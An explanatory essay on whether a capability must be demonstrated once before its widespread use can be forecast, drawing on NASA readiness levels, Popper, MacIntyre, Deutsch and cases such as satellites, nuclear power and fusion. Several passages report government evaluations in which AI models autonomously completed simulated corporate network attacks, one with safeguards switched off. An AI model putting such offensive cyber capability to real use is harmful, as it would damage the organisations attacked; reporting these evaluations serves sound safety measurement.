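# Must a capability be demonstrated once before its widespread use can be predicted?

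## What does the claim say, and what counts as a demonstration?

According to one rule of thumb in technology forecasting, nobody can justifiably predict that a new capability will become routine until at least one working instance of it exists. A *capability* here is the ability of a technology or an AI system to do a specified task. A *working instance*, or first success, is one real case in which a system did the whole task, however much help it had and however many tries it took. *Routine use* begins when ordinary people or firms use the capability as a matter of course, without its developers present.

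The rule has no standard wording or recognised author. The most similar published claims concern the delay between laboratory and market. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, allows at least ten years of steady improvement between a laboratory demonstration and a dependable robot. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that what AI systems can do only under favourable conditions "may soon become widespread". Both claims are about what follows a demonstration, but neither says that a forecast requires one, so the rule is a stronger claim.

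### One success in ten tries

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task over many steps, attempts a long task ten times and completes it once. No machine had completed the task before. What can an observer reasonably predict after this success that they could not have predicted before it?

Real cases come close to this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, though AISI's *How fast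 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave its result as 3 of 10.

After one demonstration, the observer has learned that the task is possible for a system of this kind. They can also expect the same system to succeed at the task again, provided that they can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. How often it will succeed is much less clear, because one success in ten independent tries is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to about 45%. The observer has learned almost nothing about price, demand, law or how the system behaves without its makers present, and routine use depends on all of these.

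Kapoor and colleagues similarly hold that a one-off success may be evidence that a task is feasible but little evidence about how a typical attempt would go. Yet their own experiment led them to warn about widespread use. They asked an agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it through Apple's App Store review, and the agent got the app published. They told Apple four weeks before they told the public, because agents might soon submit apps at scale. A defender of the rule would say that this warning became legitimate when Apple approved the app. But Kapoor and colleagues choose tasks that they think an agent could in theory complete, so they had some grounds for expecting success beforehand. A sceptic can ask why those grounds did not already justify a warning.

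### Three readings

The rule can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

On the *strict reading*, no prediction of routine use is justified before a working instance exists. A single forecast made before the first success, on grounds that were good enough at the time, would refute this claim. A critic has to examine the forecaster's reasons as well as the result, because a lucky guess can come true and a well-grounded forecast can fail when a war or a bankruptcy intervenes. Assessing the strict reading is therefore partly a matter for philosophy.

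The *dated reading* is more permissive. It holds that before a working instance exists, one may say that routine use is possible or likely, but not when it will come. Dated forecasts would refute this reading if they were right more often than chance and came from a method the forecasters had stated beforehand. A single correct date would not be enough, since many people guess dates and some will be right by luck. The reading also needs a margin of error, because the interesting dispute is over forecasts narrow enough to plan by, not ones like "before the year 3000".

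Anyone who accepts the dated reading has to give up forecasts that a capability won't arrive this year, as well as forecasts that it will. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

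On the *comparative reading*, predictions made after a working instance are more accurate on average than those made before it, so no single case can settle the claim. A researcher would have to collect forecasts of routine use for many capabilities and compare the errors of those made before the first success with the errors of those made after. If the later forecasts were no more accurate, the reading would be false. Later forecasts usually cover less time, which alone would make them more accurate, so a fair test pairs forecasts that look equally far ahead. The comparison is also subject to a selection effect, because every capability with a working instance is possible, whereas some of the early forecasts are about things that never worked.

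The strict reading implies the ban on dates, because a dated prediction is still a prediction. A person can reject both and still hold the comparative reading, under which early forecasts are possible but likely to be worse.

### Necessary or sufficient, existing or widespread

The strict and dated readings make a working instance *necessary* for certain predictions. Neither makes it *sufficient*, which would mean that one success justifies predicting routine use. Justified forecasts made before any success are evidence against necessity, while demonstrated capabilities that nobody adopted are evidence against sufficiency. An enthusiast who offers a demonstration as proof of a coming market is assuming sufficiency, which is not part of the rule.

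It also matters whether the forecaster is predicting that a capability will exist, meaning that some system somewhere will do the task, or that people will use it widely. If the rule applied to existence, every first success would be unpredictable by definition. Few people who repeat the rule can want that, because engineers and investors act on forecasts of first successes whenever they start on something new. The rule is at least arguable when the forecast is about wide use.

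Once a capability has been demonstrated, nobody needs to predict whether it is possible. In *About FrontierMath*, for example, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, calls AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics "an existence proof" and then turns to the remaining questions, starting with how significant the results are.

Wide use of a technology depends on *diffusion*, its spread through possible users over time, and diffusion has causes besides the technology's invention. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives the microcomputer as an example. According to the report, inventors had the machine in 1970, but businesses and homes adopted it only in combination with spreadsheets, word processors, e-mail and the browser. A forecaster in 1970 had a working microcomputer to examine but still lacked most of what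 was needed to predict its wide use.

### The steps from idea to routine use

The established scale for the earlier part of this route comes from NASA. According to the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that other government agencies and organisations now use the scale too, some with their own definitions.

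NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 3 as "Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof of concept", meaning that laboratory tests have confirmed predictions about the most important parts. The National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* defines level 6 as "System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment (ground or space)". A relevant environment reproduces the critical conditions of use. Demonstration in the operational environment, where the technology will actually be used, comes at level 7. (NASA's table also has "operational" in its level 6 heading, but the description beneath it has "relevant".) Level 9 is "Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations".

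A capability that has been "demonstrated once" could be at almost any level from 3 up. One laboratory test may be enough for level 3, and one prototype run for level 6. Even for level 9, NASA's description requires only that the final product operate successfully "in an actual mission". The levels measure how complete the system is and how real its surroundings are, not how many times it has succeeded. A working instance, meaning one real case of the whole task, corresponds to level 7 at the earliest, because up to level 6 the surroundings may still be a substitute for the real ones.

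| Step | What has happened | Nearest NASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Principle understood | People know why the thing should work | 1–2 |
| Parts shown to work | Components, then a prototype, pass tests in stand-in conditions | 3–6 |
| One working instance | A system has done the whole real task once | 7 at the earliest |
| Repeatable success | The system succeeds again on the same kind of task | No level of its own |
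| Reliable product | The finished system works under ordinary conditions without its developers | 8–9, in part |
| First customers | Early adopters pay for it | Beyond the scale |
| Routine use | Ordinary people or firms use it as a matter of course | Beyond the scale |

The last two rows need another source because a technology can be fully proven, at NASA's level 9, and still have only one customer. NASA's example is the fuel cell that made electricity aboard the space shuttle. The National Research Council describes a sequence that extends to commercial use, from theoretical conception and laboratory prototype through niche markets to mass adoption and, eventually, obsolescence. It places the search for funding, when many technologies falter, between the prototype and the niche market. The council defines a "nascent technology" at this point as one that has worked in a research environment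 but that nobody has refined enough for production.

The steps come in order, but the time between them varies. NASA reports that chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that one of its managers called "almost meteoric". Two steps can also happen at once. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. At least among the models AISI tested, there was no stage of occasional success, so a forecaster who assumed that the first success was a fluke would have been wrong.

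### What "demonstrated" leaves open

People can agree that someone has demonstrated a capability but mean quite different things by "demonstrated", depending on the number of tries, the amount of human help, who witnessed it and what the task was.

Repeated attempts measure *reliability*, which is how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task under ordinary conditions. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran one agent ten times on each of a set of computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

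Models can rank differently depending on whether we count the tasks they solve at least once or the share of runs that succeed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, and gives each model four tries at each of 69 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, against 24.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Claude would be the better choice for someone who wants the work done today, because it succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and Gemini in 10.1%.

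A few runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. In *HospitalBench* (2026), 2 of 15 runs completed all five sub-tasks in a chain, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 1.7 to 40.5%. The interval is only descriptive, because the runs mix different chores, starting points and models. Outsiders often don't know how many attempts were made. Brooks complains that robot videos come with no record of how many takes they needed.

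Many AI researchers include a success rate when they define what a system can do. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AISI estimated that, in its test setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. A system with a short 80% horizon may well complete a much longer task once.

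Human help is harder to count than tries. The App Store agent needed Kapoor and colleagues to intervene five times. They attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or to a software crash and only one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details, but they concede that classing the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. The setup also took about eight hours of human work before the agent began. Brooks describes similar help in robotics laboratories, where graduate students do all they can to get a robot through its demonstration. He adds that a person sometimes operates the robot in a video by remote control.

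It also matters who checked the result. Kapoor and colleagues found that accounts of long, realistic agent trials often come only from the people who ran them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set a stricter standard for mathematics. They judge that the open problems AI has solved so far do not amount to a systematic study of what it can do. Their test gives every model the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per problem, with no human help, and requires each proof in Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This is consistent with the earlier successes, since the test includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, but it shows that a model can be far from having a general ability even after AI has solved a few celebrated problems.

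Perhaps the most contentious question is whether the task was the real one. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. It counts as a success if the task was to get an app through Apple's review, but less clearly so if the task was to make a good app. The question matters more for Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

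The models took over that simulated network, so a working instance of that capability exists. Whether it is also a working instance of breaking into a well-defended company depends on how broadly one describes the task. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on readiness levels for AI, credits Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with the general point that one can meaningfully state an AI technology's readiness only after specifying how general its performance has to be. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Zero Energy and still disagree about whether the rule now permits a forecast.

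## Can anyone predict in principle what nobody has yet made work?

The best philosophical support for the strict reading is an argument about knowledge that Karl Popper made in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper set out to refute historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or patterns. He was thinking of theories like Marx's, but the argument also applies to technology, because every invention adds to what people know.

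McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps of Popper's argument. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism collapses.

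The answer depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough notes that Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. Popper also said he had a formal proof, though he expected many readers to doubt its significance.

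The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applies the idea to inventions in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that "to say what a wheel is just is to invent it". In his example, which he credits to Popper, someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it.

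Neither philosopher was defending a rule about working instances, but someone who holds the strict reading could extend their reasoning like this:

1. To predict that a capability will become routine, a forecaster has to say what the capability is.
2. If the capability depends on an invention that nobody has made, saying what it is means describing the invention.
3. Anyone who can describe the invention has already made it.
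4. So nobody can predict the routine use of a capability before someone has invented it.

### Where the argument stops

MacIntyre limits his claim to *radically* new concepts. He doesn't count the flying machine as one, because anyone who knew what a bird was and what a machine was could put the two ideas together. Most capabilities that forecasters argue about, such as a robot that folds laundry, are also new combinations of familiar ideas.

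MacIntyre also limits his claim to predictions with rational grounds. Jules Verne may have foretold aeroplanes and submarines, but MacIntyre says this was only in the sense that Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, foretold aeroplanes in the sixteenth century. The restriction is fair, and the strict reading needs it too, because that reading is a claim about which forecasts are justified.

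The more serious problem with the third premise is that "invent" can mean having an idea or making it work. When the Stone Age conversation ends, the predictor has the concept of a wheel, but nobody has a wheel. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s, and nobody completed one for about another century. MacIntyre's argument doesn't make it incoherent to have predicted during that time that someone would build one. If the argument is sound, it rules out predictions made before anyone has the idea, whereas the strict reading rules out predictions until the thing works, which may be decades later.

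MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. He imagines a program that looks at statements nobody has proved or disproved and picks out some that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He believes such a program is impossible because of a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, which shows that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether it is provable. But the program needs to find only some of the provable statements, and Church's theorem doesn't rule that out. It also doesn't rule out a forecasting method that is right most of the time. MacIntyre says that his premise comes from an area of some logical controversy, and that he is not offering a proof that prediction is impossible.

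### Describing the wheel by what it does

People often identify an invention by its function, but the second premise assumes that a forecaster can identify one only by describing how it works. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could describe its function but not its design.

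Suppose the Stone Age forecaster in MacIntyre's example says instead, "Within our grandchildren's lifetimes, one person will be able to move a load that four people have to drag today." The listener understands this at once, and later generations could check whether it came true. The forecaster hasn't mentioned a rim, a hub or an axle, and hasn't invented anything.

The forecaster might also have reasons for the prediction. A load slides more easily over ice than over mud, and a log that four people struggle to drag will roll when one person pushes it. The forecaster can infer from this that the effort depends on how the load meets the ground as well as on its weight, so there may be a way to move a heavy load with less effort.

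A forecast that one person will be able to move the load is less informative than a forecast of wheels. A greased track, a set of rollers or a tame ox would also make it come true, and each would have different consequences. Wheels need fairly firm, level ground, so a forecaster who didn't know that the solution would be a wheel couldn't have predicted roads. Nor could they have predicted how widely the solution would be used, because that depends on cost and convenience, which depend partly on the design. The forecaster could include these in the forecast, for example by predicting a *cheap* way for one person to move the load, but would then need evidence that it could be cheap.

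Popper's point does hold for the content of a discovery, since anyone who predicted the design of the wheel would have invented it by doing so. But that doesn't rule out having good reason to expect a device that did the wheel's job.

Mises Wire makes a more general criticism of Popper. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have yet, then by definition nobody has it now, but that doesn't show how much of the future depends on it. People can also know some things about the future without knowing everything. Popper accepted part of this. According to McDonough, he said that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and he allowed that economists might predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecast that people will adopt a device with a stated function if it costs less than a stated amount has the same conditional form.

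### What can stand in for a working instance?

Being able to describe a function is no reason to think that anything can perform it, since people can describe a machine that runs for ever without fuel. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen is sceptical of claims about far-fetched possibilities because we can't describe the imagined situations in enough relevant detail to tell whether they are possible. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* replies that the same argument would undermine everyday claims about what is possible, since we rarely spell those out in detail either. Van Inwagen's worry is still a good reason to ask forecasters for evidence beyond a vivid description. At least four kinds of such evidence can be available before a working example exists.

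A forecaster can use an accepted theory to check that no known law forbids a function, and sometimes to work out how much speed, energy or material it would take. People reasoned this way about satellites and the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had made either. Theory can also count against a forecast, as thermodynamics does against a perpetual motion machine. But something can be consistent with physics and still be beyond what anyone can build. Physics allows a cable that reaches from the equator into space and carries cargo up it, yet nobody can make a cable both long enough and strong enough.

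**A natural example** is something nobody built that already performs the function. Birds are heavier than air and fly, so no law of nature prevents heavier-than-air flight. Brains are the natural example in arguments about machine intelligence, including those of the AI forecaster Ege Erdil. A natural example is better evidence than a theory in one respect, because it shows that the function is possible with real materials. But it may not help engineers if they can't make or copy those materials.

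**Working parts** reduce the number of things that could go wrong, and sometimes allow a rough calculation of how often the whole machine will work. If a machine needs five parts that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, it will work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This calculation leaves out problems that arise only when the parts are combined. For example, an engine that runs smoothly on a bench can still shake a wing to pieces.

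A scale model brings the parts together, but size can change the result. If an engineer who has flown a small glider builds one twice as long, wide and tall from the same materials, it will weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. For wings of the same shape at the same angle, lift is proportional to area times the square of airspeed, so the larger glider has to fly about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) to stay up. A glider ten times the size of the model would have to fly about 3.2 times as fast. The engineer could correct for this using the theory of lift, but would get it wrong knowing only that the model had flown.

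### Reasoning from similar things

Three of these four kinds of evidence assume a similarity, whether between the aircraft and the bird, the assembled machine and its parts on the bench, or the full-size glider and the model. Some philosophers think much of our knowledge of what is possible comes from this kind of reasoning. Roca-Royes (2017), in *Similarity and Possibility*, proposes that we know what could happen to a thing but hasn't by extrapolating from what has happened to similar things. For example, we know that an unbroken cup could break because similar cups have broken.

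Part of this account could support the strict reading, because it makes knowledge of possibilities depend on real cases. But the real case can involve a different object, so birds and models could count as evidence. Roca-Royes is writing about concrete things that exist, so a forecaster who wants to apply her account to an unbuilt aircraft has to ask instead whether existing wood, cloth and engines could do what a bird's body already does.

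Similarity can mislead. Birds showed that flight was possible, but many would-be aviators wrongly concluded from them that a flying machine had to flap its wings.

Schoonen (2022), in *Possibility, Relevant Similarity, and Structural Knowledge*, turns this difficulty into an objection. A similarity is relevant only if the shared features are connected in the right way to the property in question. Philosophers who rely on similarity therefore have to explain how we know about these connections, or why we can manage without knowing them, perhaps through mental shortcuts. For flight, the connection is between wing shape, airspeed and lift. Someone who understood it could see that a fixed wing might be enough and that feathers were not needed.

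The argument from brains is weaker in this respect, because there is no comparable agreement about which features of a brain make it intelligent. Someone who thinks the pattern of information processing matters will see a computer as relevantly similar to a brain, while someone who thinks living tissue matters won't. Both can accept that brains prove intelligence is possible for some physical system and still disagree about whether a computer could be such a system.

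Prelević, in *Modal Empiricism and Knowledge of De Re Possibilities*, argues that Roca-Royes's account doesn't prove what she claims, even about the possibilities it should explain most easily. Wallner (2023), in *The Problem of Modal Epistemic Friction, Similarity, Essence and Induction*, argues that it shares a problem with rival accounts, roughly that they need some constraint to rule out impossibilities. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, grants that her method can't establish some claims about possibility, but counts some of these limits as virtues.

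That seems the right attitude for forecasting. If nobody can show that a proposed capability relevantly resembles something in nature or the laboratory, the forecaster needs a theory to predict it. Without either, the strict reading is correct, and the capability must be demonstrated before its widespread use can be predicted.

### Deutsch on prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch defends the strict reading with an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the invention. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he contrasts prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, with prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He says, in a passage quoted in Zender's online notes, that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events.

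On this view, nobody can predict that "one person will move the load", even though the prediction doesn't describe a wheel, because whether anyone ever moves the load still depends on knowledge that nobody has. Deutsch's principle also rules out giving odds, so it threatens the dated reading too, which allows people to call routine use likely. His objection to odds is part of a wider dispute with Bayesianism, which Walker's *Against Bayesianism* describes as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities.

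The examples in Zender's notes are nuclear power and the internet. People in 1900 hadn't conceived of either, let alone judged them unlikely. Anyone giving odds on the main energy sources of the year 2000 would have left out nuclear power, and so set the odds on the others too high. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of *which* technology will win. It is a weaker reason to distrust a forecast that some technology will do a stated job, because an unforeseen invention may make that forecast come true.

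A bigger difficulty for the defender is that a technology's spread still depends on new knowledge after the first success. People have to learn how to make the device cheaply, how to repair it and what else it is good for, and someone may invent a better alternative. If Deutsch's principle rules out forecasts of routine use before a working instance exists, it also rules out most of them afterwards. MacIntyre describes three other sources of unpredictability that can affect whether a technology spreads and that a demonstration doesn't remove: decisions that people haven't made yet, situations in which everyone is trying to outguess everyone else, and pure accident.

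The principle also contains the word "significantly", which makes it a matter of degree. Some capabilities depend on a discovery that nobody can describe, while others need a few years of ordinary engineering. In some fields new knowledge has arrived at a fairly steady rate. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. This held approximately for decades, although it required techniques that nobody had in 1975. Deutsch could answer that this was a lucky prophecy, or that the industry made it come true by treating it as a target. The second answer is plausible, but if it is right, a forecast can still be a useful guide to knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

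Deutsch accepts that we can know what is possible. In *Finding Our Way*, a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, he says that the future is unpredictable and that nothing guarantees civilisation will survive, but that we know in principle how it can. He would therefore let a forecaster say that an undemonstrated capability is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Which readings survive

The strict reading holds for radically new concepts, but it makes little difference there, because nobody can state the forecasts it rules out. It is too strong for a capability that people can already describe by its function. A theory or a natural example may show that the function is possible, and people may already pay someone to do the job by hand, which shows that they want it. Together these can justify calling routine use likely, as long as nothing suggests that the cost will stay too high.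 Someone who fully accepts Deutsch's principle will disagree, but they must be almost as sceptical after the first success as before it, so they can't treat that success as the dividing line.

The comparative reading is untouched, because it is a claim about average errors and only a record of forecasts can test it.

The claim that a capability must be demonstrated first is most plausible when the prediction includes a date. Birds were as good a proof of heavier-than-air flight in 1500 as in 1900, so nobody could have used them to predict which century would produce an aeroplane. To date a forecast, people need evidence that changes over time, such as the falling weight of engines or the growing number of parts that work. They also need to know how much is still missing. Popper's argument is most useful here, because the missing piece may be an idea that nobody has had. The argument doesn't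 prove that dates are impossible to predict, since progress is sometimes as regular as it was in Moore's chips, but anyone who gives a date needs a reason to expect that regularity in their own case.

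## What happened to forecasts made before there was a working instance?

Some forecasts of new technologies made before the first working instance have come true, as have some made after it. The table sorts seven well-known cases outside AI.

| | Became routine | Not routine by the forecast date, or ever |
|---|---|---|
| **No working instance when people made the forecast** | Communication satellites; nuclear power | Commercial fusion power; molecular nanotechnology |
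| **Working instance already existed** | Powered flight | Bell rocket belt; supersonic passenger travel |

Satellites and nuclear power help test whether a working instance is necessary for predicting widespread use, while the rocket belt and supersonic travel help test whether one is sufficient. The number of cases of each kind doesn't show how common that kind is, because people remember these cases for being remarkable.

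### Communication satellites

*Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) proposed relaying radio and television around the world from stations in orbit, twelve years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for science fiction, was then an electronics officer in the Royal Air Force, and much of his paper is calculation.

Clarke started from orbital mechanics. A body orbiting just above the atmosphere travels at 8 km per second and circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Orbital period grows as the radius to the power 3/2, so an orbit 6.4 times as wide takes about 16 times as long, or 24 hours. Clarke put the radius of this orbit at 42,000 km. A station there, above the equator, would turn with the Earth and appear fixed in the sky, so aerials on the ground would never have to move. Three such stations could cover the globe.

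Clarke then checked whether engineers could build the system. He calculated that about 1.2 kilowatts could broadcast to the whole hemisphere below, less than half of what the London television service used for an area under fifty miles in radius. Mirrors could collect sunlight to run the station, which would need stored power for at most 69 minutes a day.

The launch was harder. In the rocket equation, V = v ln R, V is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and R is its fully fuelled mass divided by its mass without fuel. Clarke needed a V of 10 km per second and assumed a v of 3.3, which makes R about 20. He raised this to 37 because gravity slows the rocket as it climbs. A rocket could carry that much fuel only if it was built in stages.

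Clarke therefore had an accepted theory and a working part, the German V-2 rocket, and he thought the station needed rockets only twice as fast as those engineers were already designing. He admitted that nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could travel between the ground and outer space, and he suggested testing this with surplus V-2s or by listening for echoes from the Moon.

Some of his details were wrong. He expected crews to live on the stations, with regular rockets bringing supplies and replacements. This was reasonable when radio equipment depended on valves that burned out. But Bell Laboratories invented the transistor two years later, and the satellites that followed were uncrewed. He also thought atomic-powered rockets were probably less than twenty years away, but none has flown yet.

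Clarke was too cautious about when the satellites would arrive. In *Peacetime Uses for V-2 Rocket*, a letter to the same magazine earlier that year, Clarke (1945) had put relay stations "perhaps half a century ahead". But NASA had a communication satellite, Syncom 2, in a 24-hour orbit by 1963. Syncom 3 became the first to stay above one spot in 1964, according to UN News (2008), and the first commercial one, Early Bird, followed in April 1965. David Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, a history for NASA, writes that Early Bird had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price.

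Clarke's paper seems to have had little lasting effect. Whalen suggests that John Pierce of Bell Laboratories was the first person to assess the finances carefully, in 1954 and 1955. Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once, whereas the first transatlantic telephone cable would carry 36 and cost $30–50 million. At the cable's price per call, the satellite's capacity would be worth roughly $0.8–1.4 billion, and Pierce wondered whether a satellite would be worth a billion. He had this evidence of demand two years before anyone put anything into orbit.

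Clarke's physics and Pierce's figures made routine use look likely, not merely possible, so they are strong evidence against the strict reading but much weaker evidence against the dated one. Clarke gave no calculation for his half-century estimate, and he could hardly have foreseen that the superpowers would build large missiles for other reasons and that engineers would convert them to launch satellites. Specialists were still misjudging the timing in 1962, when the US Defense Department cancelled Advent, its 24-hour satellite. According to Whalen, people took the cancellation as the end of such satellites, a year before Syncom 2.

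### Nuclear power

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech about splitting atoms. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of getting energy this way to be "moonshine". In a fuller version of his words, Rutherford was more careful and spoke only about "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

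The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* recounts that another physicist, Leo Szilard, read about the speech the next day and thought of a different method. If a neutron could break up an atomic nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of these could break up another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and listed power production among its uses.

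Szilard's grounds were weaker than Clarke's, though people often tell this as the story of a visionary who proved a sceptic wrong. As the Nuclear Museum notes, scientists still didn't know which elements would create a chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further nuclei that each broken nucleus causes to break. If 1,000 nuclei break and k is 0.9, only about 5 break in the fiftieth round after that, but if k is 1.1, about 117,000 do. Szilard knew of no material with a k above 1, so he could justifiably say that nuclear power was possible, but hardly that it was likely.

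The evidence improved greatly before anyone had built a reactor. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and within months physicists had found that each split releases more than one new neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's team then measured k in piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a reaction, and used the results to calculate how large a pile had to be to sustain one. The full-sized pile worked at the first attempt, on 2 December 1942. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened at Obninsk in the Soviet Union in 1954, 21 years after Rutherford's speech.

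Fermi could forecast the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction because his experiments measured how far he still was from achieving it. Szilard had no such measurement in 1934, so he could not have predicted when it would happen.

### Fusion and nanotechnology

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No power station was selling fusion electricity in 1975, and none is today.

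Bhabha had the same kinds of evidence as Clarke. Fusion occurs naturally in the Sun, and people had already started the reaction on Earth in hydrogen bombs. But Clarke could compare the rockets he needed with those being designed, whereas nobody in 1955 knew how much more work controlled fusion would take. Physicists had to confine a gas at many millions of degrees for long enough to gain energy from it, and they discovered many of the ways it escapes only by building machines that failed to hold it.

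People can still disagree about whether a working instance of fusion power exists. In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility delivered about 2 megajoules of laser light to a fuel pellet and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy out. This was a first success for physics, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment did not show that fusion can produce net electricity.

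People still disagree about whether molecular nanotechnology is possible. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Some enthusiasts in the 1990s expected assemblers early in this century, but forty years after the book nobody has made one.

Drexler's natural example was the living cell, which contains molecular machines that build proteins to order. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that assemblers would have no such fingers and would guide chemical reactions, as enzymes do. The cell shows that some molecular machines are possible, but those machines work in water and join a narrow range of molecules, so the cell is weak evidence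 for an assembler that can build almost anything.

The missed dates don't show that fusion power or assemblers will never come. Someone who said in 1955 only that fusion power was likely some day may still be right, though such a forecast is very hard to prove wrong.

### Does anyone know what to do next?

Forecasts made after a first success can fail too. In *Not even wrong* (2017), the technology analyst Benedict Evans proposes predicting which demonstrated technologies will develop further by asking whether each has a roadmap, meaning that people know what to change next to improve it.

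The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could carry one person a few hundred metres. Engineers could already see how to improve it by replacing wood and fabric with aluminium and building more and bigger engines. Six years later, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Evans thinks people could have predicted the next couple of decades of progress from the Flyer, and says some did. They might not have predicted the jet engine, which later made flying cheap enough for mass travel.

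The rocket packs of the 1960s, such as Bell's well-known rocket belt, could also carry one person a few hundred metres. They flew for 21 seconds, and Evans notes that sixty years of work have raised this only to about 30 seconds. A longer flight needs more fuel, but the added fuel makes the pack heavier, so it needs still more fuel.

The rocket equation shows how bad this gets. For a hovering pilot, flight time is proportional to ln R. Suppose that a sixth of the take-off weight is fuel, so that R is 1.2, and that the flight lasts 21 seconds. A flight of one minute would then need an R of about 1.7, and ten minutes would need about 180. If the pilot and empty pack weighed 120 kg, they would have to take off at about 22 tonnes, even if the extra fuel tanks weighed nothing. Anyone who knew the equation could have predicted in the 1960s, with a working rocket belt in front of them, that it would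 not become a way to get to work. (Packs with small jet engines fly for several minutes, but they are a different technology and are not routine either.)

Some technologies have no roadmap until long after they first work. Evans points out that people were using car phones in the late 1940s, but the equipment filled the boot of a car, a city could carry only dozens of calls at once, and nobody knew how to solve either problem. Shrinking the phone took the computer revolution, and carrying millions of calls took cellular networks. He concludes that mobile phones reached the stage of the Wright Flyer only in the 1970s. A forecaster in 1947 who treated the car phone as proof of a coming mass market would have been right, but about half a century early.

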